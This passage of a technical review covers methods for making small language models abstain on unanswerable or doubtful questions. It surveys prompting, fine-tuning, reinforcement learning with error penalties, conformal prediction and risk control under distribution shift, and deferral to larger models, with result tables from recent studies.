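*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller reasoning models on mathematics problems with no solution, such as one that uses an undefined operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Two Qwen-derived models with 7 and 14 billion parameters declined 21% and 37% of the problems, while Qwen3 8B and 14B declined 47% and 54%. The larger model in each family declined more often, but Qwen3 8B declined more often than the older 14B model.

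When the models failed to decline, they either invented a missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens. A phone would use time and battery generating those tokens and still produce no reply. Yet the models often had the information they needed to decline. When the researchers interrupted the long reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly declined more than half of these problems. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier using the models' internal states could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy.

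Liu and colleagues used such a classifier to monitor the model as it reasoned and steer it towards declining to answer when the problem looked unsolvable. For a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 62% to 61%. The average response to an unsolvable problem shrank from 5,088 tokens to 2,419. The method needs labelled examples, in this case 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, and access to the model's internal states. It also addresses flaws in the question, which are easier to define than gaps in the model's knowledge.

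### Prompting a small model to decline

The easiest method is to instruct the model to abstain when it does not know the answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction stopped GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from inventing any answers in a 50-question test, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Qwen3.5 4B's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that small models may respond less well.

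*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) proposes a method that does not rely on the model to decline. A program sends the model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random position among the options. If both replies are the same, the program keeps the answer; otherwise it abstains.

They tested Granite 3.3 2B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the average share of all questions with each outcome. A right answer is "lost" if the model answered the original question correctly but the method abstained.

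| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 40.3% | 0% | 40.3% |
| "I don't know" option alone | 38.0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Abstain when token entropy is high | 32.0% | 4.6% | 36.6% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is right | 32.6% | 0% | 32.6% |
| Second Guess | 20.1% | 9.3% | 29.4% |

Second Guess abstained on roughly 29% of questions. This halved the errors and lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it removed. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have removed only about 12 percentage points of errors and lost about 18 points of right answers, so a change of answer helps identify errors.

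The result for asking the model whether its answer is right looks too good. It implies that four small models checked 1,600 answers and never rejected a right one, yet similar self-checks did poorly in other studies. If the count omits some rejections, the advantage of Second Guess is larger than the table suggests.

Adding the "I don't know" option itself had little effect. On one dataset, Qwen3 4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to some other option. The method therefore mostly detects unstable guesses, and shuffling the options before asking again might work as well. The main comparisons do not include this simpler method.

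Second Guess helped most where the models were weak. The total in the last column fell by more than 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset where it had answered 32% of questions correctly, but did not fall for Qwen3 4B on one where it had answered about 85% correctly. The method needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities, but it doubles the number of queries. It also works only for multiple-choice questions. For open questions, a developer would need a way to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

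### Training on examples of declining

A developer can also fine-tune a model on questions paired with "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, R-Tuning, that builds its examples around the apparent limits of the model's knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B learned to decline selectively only when the "I don't know" examples used questions it could not answer.

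To learn when to decline, a small model needs its own list of questions it cannot answer. Qwen3.5 397B answered 30% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and the 4B model answered 13%. Training examples based on what the larger model knows would therefore teach the smaller one to answer many questions it cannot answer correctly. Making a separate list requires running the small model on a large set of questions with known answers, but once trained, the model needs no extra computation to decline.

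### Penalties for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for deciding well. Terven and colleagues used a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and gave these rewards:

- right answer: 1 − τ
- wrong answer: −τ
- "I don't know": 0

The expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right is *p* − τ, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above τ. The prompt includes the threshold, so the same model can be given a low one for a quiz and a high one for medical questions.

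They trained Qwen3-14B, which is larger than the usual limit for a small model, on 504 TriviaQA questions, then tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions. The table gives averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 for the best of four training variants. It also includes two methods, explained below, that leave the model unchanged and filter its answers.

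| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: average reward | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
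| Answer selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always decline | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but on TriviaQA the model scored barely higher than one that always declined. The other three variants scored below zero. Results also varied too much between training runs to establish whether any variant was better than another.

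One difficulty is that a model has to decline sometimes before training can reinforce declining. The training program samples eight responses to a question and compares the reward for each with the average for the others. If all eight are answers, some right and some wrong, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6 with τ = 0.6. With τ = 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect on what the model learns. It matters only when at least one response is "I don't know". Fine-tuning on examples of declining before reinforcement learning may therefore help a small model that almost never declines.

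Terven and colleagues had earlier trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. When trained with penalties for errors, the models earned average rewards of −0.004 and −0.034 on TriviaQA, compared with about −0.14 and −0.37 when training rewarded only right answers. The penalties removed most of the loss from wrong guesses, but neither small model did better than one that never answered. Qwen3-14B reached 0.034 in the same test. The models did not all start from the same kind of training, so size may not explain the difference.

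### A separate judge of the answers

The confidence filter and the answer selector both run after the original Qwen3-14B has written an answer, and they control whether it is shown. The filter uses P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is right, calibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions.

The selector replaces P(True) with a trained prediction of whether an answer is right. The researchers had the model answer 2,000 questions four times each and marked the 8,000 answers as right or wrong. They then trained a small set of added weights to predict each mark from the question and answer alone. After calibration, the system shows an answer only if its predicted chance of being right is above the threshold.

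On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Its AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True). Most of the extra answers came at the threshold of 0.85, where the filter answered only 2 of 2,000 questions. At a threshold of 0.65, both answered about 40% of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the filter.

On NQ-Open, the selector again scored higher on average than the filter, but lower than always declining. With a threshold of 0.65, an answer has to be right at least 65% of the time to be worth showing, so at most 35% of the shown answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. At 0.85, the limit was 15%, and 34% were wrong. The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, so its main fault was overconfidence. Recalibrating it on NQ-Open questions might correct that, but the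 researchers deliberately kept the TriviaQA calibration to test whether it would transfer.

Strict grading accounts for some of the loss. The automatic grader accepted only listed answers, and a human review of 150 responses found that it had marked 40 correct ones wrong. Correcting the reviewed responses raised the selector's average reward on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, close enough to zero that the selector might really break even.

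The selector was also quick to train. Three runs took 1.9 hours on a single NVIDIA GB10 chip, while twelve runs of reinforcement learning took 23.7 hours. In use, it adds a checking step after every answer, as the filter does. Terven and colleagues trained it only on a 14-billion-parameter model, and a much smaller model may be a worse judge of its own answers.

### Declining too much

A model can avoid errors by rarely answering, but this makes it of little use. On the pre-October version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. That rate and its score of −1 together mean that it got at most about 1% of the questions right. When a user asked on the model's page whether it really beat the leading commercial models, OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a result by refusing often, and that the rate should be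 read alongside accuracy and how often the model answers.

A model may be right to decline nearly every question on a test this hard. Answering raises its expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and a model with 1 billion parameters may know almost none of the answers. A model abstains too much when it declines questions it would have got right. To measure this, a developer can make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

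Even without that test, we can infer from MiniCPM5-2B's results that it was probably declining selectively. It attempted 29% of the questions and got roughly 28% of those right. If it had chosen them at random, we would expect it to get about 28% right across all the questions, well above the 16% that Qwen3.5 9B got right in the same report. That is unlikely for a model with 2.6 billion parameters. It still answered too often for the scoring rule, since most of its answers were wrong and it would have scored higher by declining every question.

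The same model might also abstain on questions it could answer, such as what the capital of France is. Tests made up only of unanswerable questions cannot detect this problem, so a fair evaluation should include questions that a small model can mostly answer, and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Misspelled, dialect and noisy questions

None of these studies tests whether a model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions also declines misspelled, dialect or noisy questions that it misunderstands. The questions in AbstentionBench have missing, false or disputed content, and those in AA-Omniscience are hard but clearly written. The NQ-Open result is a reason to doubt that it would, since the selector was overconfident even when the shift was from one set of plainly written English questions to another.

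*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that models with 27 billion parameters or more decline to answer when an internal confidence signal is low, and that artificially raising the signal in Gemma 3 27B made it decline less often. Small models may work differently. If they work the same way, they will decline to answer a garbled question only if the garbling lowers their confidence, and a fluent error such as "fifty" for "fifteen" may not lower it.

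Dialect could cause the opposite problem. If most of the "I don't know" examples in the training data contain unusual spelling or grammar, a model could learn to decline any question that contains them, even one it would have answered correctly. To check for both problems, a developer could take questions the model answers correctly in standard English, have dialect speakers rewrite them, and add typing errors or background noise to other copies. The model should keep answering the versions it still gets right and decline the rest.

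## Can a limit on errors be guaranteed when inputs change?

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may still give more wrong answers than its user can accept. Statistical methods can add a limit, such as "at most 10% of the answers will be wrong", without retraining the model. But the guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the examples developers used to set the limit, so it doesn't cover an unexpected dialect or a broken microphone. In those cases, developers can recalibrate, try to detect unfamiliar inputs, or pass doubtful ones to a larger model or a person.

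### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For a 90% guarantee, it has four steps:

1. **Collect held-out questions.** The developer takes, say, 99 questions with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. **Score them.** A common score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
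3. **Choose a threshold.** The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. With *n* questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. **Build the set.** For a new question, the program scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 30%. If a speech recogniser gives "fifty" 55% and "fifteen" 45%, as in the earlier timer example, the set contains both. If it gives them 95% and 5%, the set contains only "fifty".

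The proof assumes that the new question and the held-out ones are exchangeable, which is true if they all come independently from the same source. The new question's score for its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 scores. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

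If the new question is in a dialect that the model handles badly, its score will tend to rank near the top, and the argument fails. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives an extreme case in which every held-out score is 0 and every new score is 1, so the set never contains the right answer.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with only one option. Suppose a system gives a single option for 50 of 100 questions, and is right on 40 of them, and gives every option for the other 50. Its sets include the right answer 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but if it replied only when it had a single option, 20% of its replies would be wrong.

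### Limiting the error rate among answers

Risk control limits the error rate among the answers a system gives, as Shen's certificates did. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a version that works with any uncertainty score. The method uses held-out questions with known answers to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each candidate uncertainty threshold. It selects the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this bound below the limit, and the system abstains when its uncertainty exceeds that threshold.

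For example, if a threshold lets through 300 held-out answers and 18 are wrong, the observed error rate is 6%. The 95% upper bound is just under 9%, so this threshold meets a limit of 10%.

The proof assumes that the 18 errors came from 300 independent draws with the same error rate that future answers will have, so new inputs must come from the same source as the held-out ones. Testing several thresholds requires a stricter bound on each.

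Dong and Shinnou tested seven models. The table shows how many CommonsenseQA questions the three Qwen2.5 models could answer under two limits.

| Model | Errors when answering everything | Answered, 10% limit | Answered, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24% | 62% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 77% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17% | 87% | 66% |

All three models averaged about 9% errors under the 10% limit, so the smaller models met the limit mainly by answering fewer questions. Under the 5% limit, the 3B model had no acceptable threshold in 34 of 100 trials. The uncertainty score also required ten sampled answers per question, which is a lot of computation for a phone.

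The proof does not strictly cover these results. It requires a correction for the number of thresholds, which Dong and Shinnou left out of their experiments. They cite a testing method that does not need the correction, but that method has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their published algorithm continues past it.

### A limit on the average can hide a group

Suppose 10% of the questions a system answers come from dialect speakers, and it gets 40% of those wrong. It can still meet an overall limit of 10% if its error rate for everyone else is about 6.7%:

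0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 6.7% ≈ 10%

The guarantee holds, but dialect speakers get wrong answers six times as often as other users. It can also fail if the mix of users changes. If dialect speakers' share rises to 20%, the overall error rate rises to about 13%, even though the model is no worse for either group.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using easy, medium and hard questions from ARC-Challenge, the school science test. They set a single threshold using equal numbers of each, then made half of the test questions hard. The third and fourth columns of the table show how often the error rate exceeded the 10% limit.

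| Model | Limit broken without a shift, one threshold | Limit broken after the shift, one threshold | Limit broken after the shift, a threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11% of trials | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

Many of the violations were small. Qwen's average error rate after the shift was 9.9%, just inside the limit. Defining the groups by the model's own confidence could also have exaggerated the effect, but when the researchers used a different model's confidence instead, a single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

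Even without a shift, the limit failed about twice as often as the permitted 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to having fewer than 600 held-out questions. They also searched 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons, which probably contributed.

Their own method arranges thresholds in a hierarchy. It first checks a question against the threshold for its group and, if the question doesn't meet it, tries a broader one. The broader thresholds are set using only held-out questions that did not meet the narrower ones, since those are the questions they will be applied to in use. The method also divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the thresholds.

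Without a shift, the hierarchy never exceeded the error limit in the trials for Qwen and Llama, and exceeded it in 3% of trials for Gemma. But the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen and Gemma could not answer any questions within the limit.

Most of the added safety came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues adjusted a single threshold to match the hierarchy's share of answered questions, the threshold protected the worst-served group about as well as the hierarchy did in five of six comparisons. The hierarchy's practical advantage is that it finds a safe share automatically.

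Group limits would be harder to use for dialect. The device would have to identify the dialect, which small models do badly, and the developer would need enough labelled questions from each group. With the 5% divided among five groups, certifying a 10% error limit for one of them takes at least 44 answers without an error. A group limit could also lead the system to refuse to answer most dialect speakers, so developers need to report how often it answers each group.

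### When the model's settings change

A limit on errors can fail even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with 12 combinations of bits per weight (16, 8 or 4) and temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities.

The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models running at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%.

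| Test | Threshold from the same settings | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia topics | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| Phone commands | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

A low temperature pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which probably explains much of the loss. If two options have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, these become 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2, and 94% and 6% at 0.5. A developer who chose a threshold using a temperature of 2 might keep every option above 30%. At 0.5, the same threshold would drop the second option, even when it was right.

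The averages combine changes in temperature with changes in precision, so they do not show how much harm quantization alone does. The effect of mismatched settings also varied between models. On DBpedia, they raised Qwen2.5 7B's average coverage to 94.6%, above the target.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two repairs. The first sets a threshold for each of the 12 combinations and always uses the highest. The second estimates from the model's output which combinations might be in use, and uses the highest threshold among those. On MMLU-Pro, the first raised average coverage to 92% and the second to 97%.

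The sets, however, were too large to be of much use. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and the sets contained an average of 7.5 with the first repair, 8.6 with the second, and 7.1 even with matching settings. A correct guarantee does not keep the sets small when the model is too weak in the subject matter to rule out most of the options.

The simplest solution is to set the threshold on the exact model and settings that users will have. When Salem and colleagues did this at 16, 8 and 4 bits, the error rate among answers averaged 7% or less at every precision. The limit still failed in 8% to 15% of trials, and the models usually answered less at 4 bits:

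| Model | Answered at 16 bits | Answered at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 85% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 6% |

Changing the prompt can also affect the error rate. When researchers set a threshold for an ordinary prompt and then switched to one that asked for reasoning, 20.3% of Qwen3 4B's answers were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Rewriting the prompt in formal language made little difference.

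### Recalibrating for new questions

When the questions change, a threshold can be too strict or too loose. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on MMLU-Pro and applied them to the easier ARC-Challenge. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 29% of the questions, and Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B answered none. Thresholds set on easy questions were too loose for hard ones, and Qwen got 23% of its answers wrong. With Shen's thresholds, the error rate also exceeded the limit on a harder test.

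A modest number of labelled examples can correct this. When the threshold was set using only ARC questions, Llama answered no questions with 25 examples, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Labelling examples is practical for a planned change, such as a launch in a new region.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to held-out questions whose prompts resemble the new ones. On MMLU, its answer sets contained the right answer more reliably than standard conformal sets when the subject changed. The weighting can help only if some held-out questions are similar to the new ones.

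### Measuring distance from the training data

A system can also check whether an input is close to anything in its training data. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, developed a method that does this for classification tasks. A small added network compresses the language model's internal state into a list of numbers, which the program compares with stored lists for labelled training examples. It then combines three measurements:

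- **Similarity, *q*.** Starting with the nearest training example, the program counts how many in a row have the same predicted label as the new input and were classified correctly. It stops at the first that does not qualify.
- **Distance, *d*.** This is 1 when the nearest training example is very close and 0 when it is farther away than any distance seen in the held-out data.
- **Magnitude, *z*.** This is the network's ordinary score for each label.

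The probability of label *i* is

(2 + *q*)^(*d* · *z*(*i*)) / Σ (2 + *q*)^(*d* · *z*(*c*))

where the sum runs over all labels *c*. Suppose the scores for two labels are 2 and 0, and *q* is 98. The first label's probability is 99.99% if *d* is 1, about 72% if *d* is 0.1, and 50% if *d* is 0. An input far from the training data therefore gets low confidence even when the ordinary scores strongly favour one label.

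The system answers only if the input falls in a region where held-out accuracy was high enough for every label. Schmaltz set a target of 95% and tested Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on two tasks. The first task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Training used film reviews, and the shifted test used social media posts. The second task was to judge whether statements were true. Training used template-based sentences, and the shifted test used 245 statements written by a language model.

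The table compares the method with two alternatives that use a similar added network. One answers when ordinary confidence is at least 95%, and the other answers when a conformal set contains a single label.

| Method | Film reviews: answered | Film reviews: right | Social media posts: answered | Social media posts: right | Shifted statements: answered | Shifted statements: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
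| Ordinary confidence | 84% | 99% | 9% | 85% | 41% | 87% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 98% | 32% | 68% | 52% | 79% |
| Similarity, distance and magnitude | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 12% | 100% |

The conformal method worked on familiar reviews but failed badly on posts. Schmaltz's method made no errors on either shifted test, but it answered almost nothing. This is a serious drawback, because Phi without the added network answered 96% of the posts at the same confidence threshold and got 78% of those right. The 12% of statements that Schmaltz's method answered amounts to about 29 answers. With no errors, that is enough to support a claim that the true error rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%.

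A larger model did not solve the problem. With Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, the method found no region that met the 95% target for statements, so it rejected all of them. With a 94% target, it answered 19% of the shifted statements, and 96% of those answers were right.

The method also rejected most inputs with shuffled words, so it may be useful for detecting garbled text, though it would probably miss a fluent error such as "fifty" for "fifteen". It needs access to the training examples, but these can fit on a phone. If each example takes 1,000 numbers at 16 bits, 18,000 examples need about 36 megabytes. Open-ended answers, dialect and sensor noise would need separate tests.

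### Passing questions to a larger model

Deferral lets a system answer questions that the small model should not handle. In confidence-based routing, the small model tries each question first, and the device sends the question to a larger model if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Other systems use a router, a separate program that chooses a model based on the question alone.

Suppose a small model would get 70 of 100 questions right and a large one 90. Sending 30 questions to the large model at random would give about 76 right answers. If the 30 questions were instead chosen for low confidence and included 20 of the small model's 30 errors, the small model would get 60 of the other 70 right. If the large model got 24 of its 30 right, the total would be 84, with 70% fewer calls to the server than if the large model handled every question.

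Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, tested confidence-based routing with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 14 datasets. Token probabilities averaged over the answer and small classifiers that read the model's internal states were both better guides to which questions to send to a stronger model than the model's stated confidence. This was true of the classifiers even when they were trained only on other datasets. Danube 3.1, with 4 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o mini on the fifth of questions about everyday physical tasks where Danube was most confident.

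Chuang and colleagues also chose thresholds for each dataset using only questions from the other 13. The trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions sent was close to what they got when they chose thresholds using the dataset itself. They explain that the spread of confidence scores depends mainly on the model and how confidence is measured, and hardly on the dataset.

This helps a developer predict server costs, but not errors. As with Shen's transferred thresholds, a device that receives harder questions may still answer about the same share of them itself and get more of those wrong.

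### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

Separate routers can lose much of their value on new tasks, though some do not. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports average scores of 44.6 and 52.5 for two existing routers on three tasks they had not been trained on. Always using the largest model scored 64.5, and the paper's own router scored 66.1.

Smaller shifts hurt performance less. In *LLM Router* (2026), routers trained on science and technology questions scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower on humanities and social science than the same routers trained on all subjects. *SeLMRoute* (2026) found that routing accuracy fell on a dataset left out of training, and that leaving out a whole subject area made the task harder still.

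Two studies from October 2026 reached more pessimistic conclusions. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data when cost was ignored. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) identifies common faults in commercial routers and describes a new router that avoids them. With a well-chosen pair of models, this router did about as well as sending questions at random. Random routing can still save money, but it does not identify the questions that the small model will get wrong.

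A router that uses only the question may not have enough information to decide where to send it. *Routing Without Training* (2026) instead compares the small model's answers to differently worded prompts and uses their agreement to decide which questions to send to the cloud. This takes extra computation on the device and could miss errors that the model makes consistently.

A larger model also needs usable input. In Jung and Choi's tests, larger language models could not recover words that the speech recogniser had lost. A phone that defers because of noise should therefore send the recording as well as the transcript, if the user agrees to share it. A person who takes over needs the recording for the same reason.

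### Without a connection

An offline device can still detect doubtful inputs, but it must decline or clarify each question it would have sent to a server. At 4 bits and a 10% error limit, these would be 24% of the science questions for Qwen3 4B and 94% for Gemma 3 4B. The device could save non-urgent questions until it reconnects. For urgent ones, it needs a person nearby or a safe action chosen in advance.

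Conformal sets can help with clarification when they are small enough to make an easy question, such as "Fifteen or fifty minutes?" A list of seven options probably wouldn't be easy to answer.

The device can also track how often it abstains. If it abstained on 15% of the held-out questions and now abstains on 50%, its inputs or settings have probably changed, and the original error limit may no longer hold. A steady rate does not prove that the limit still holds.
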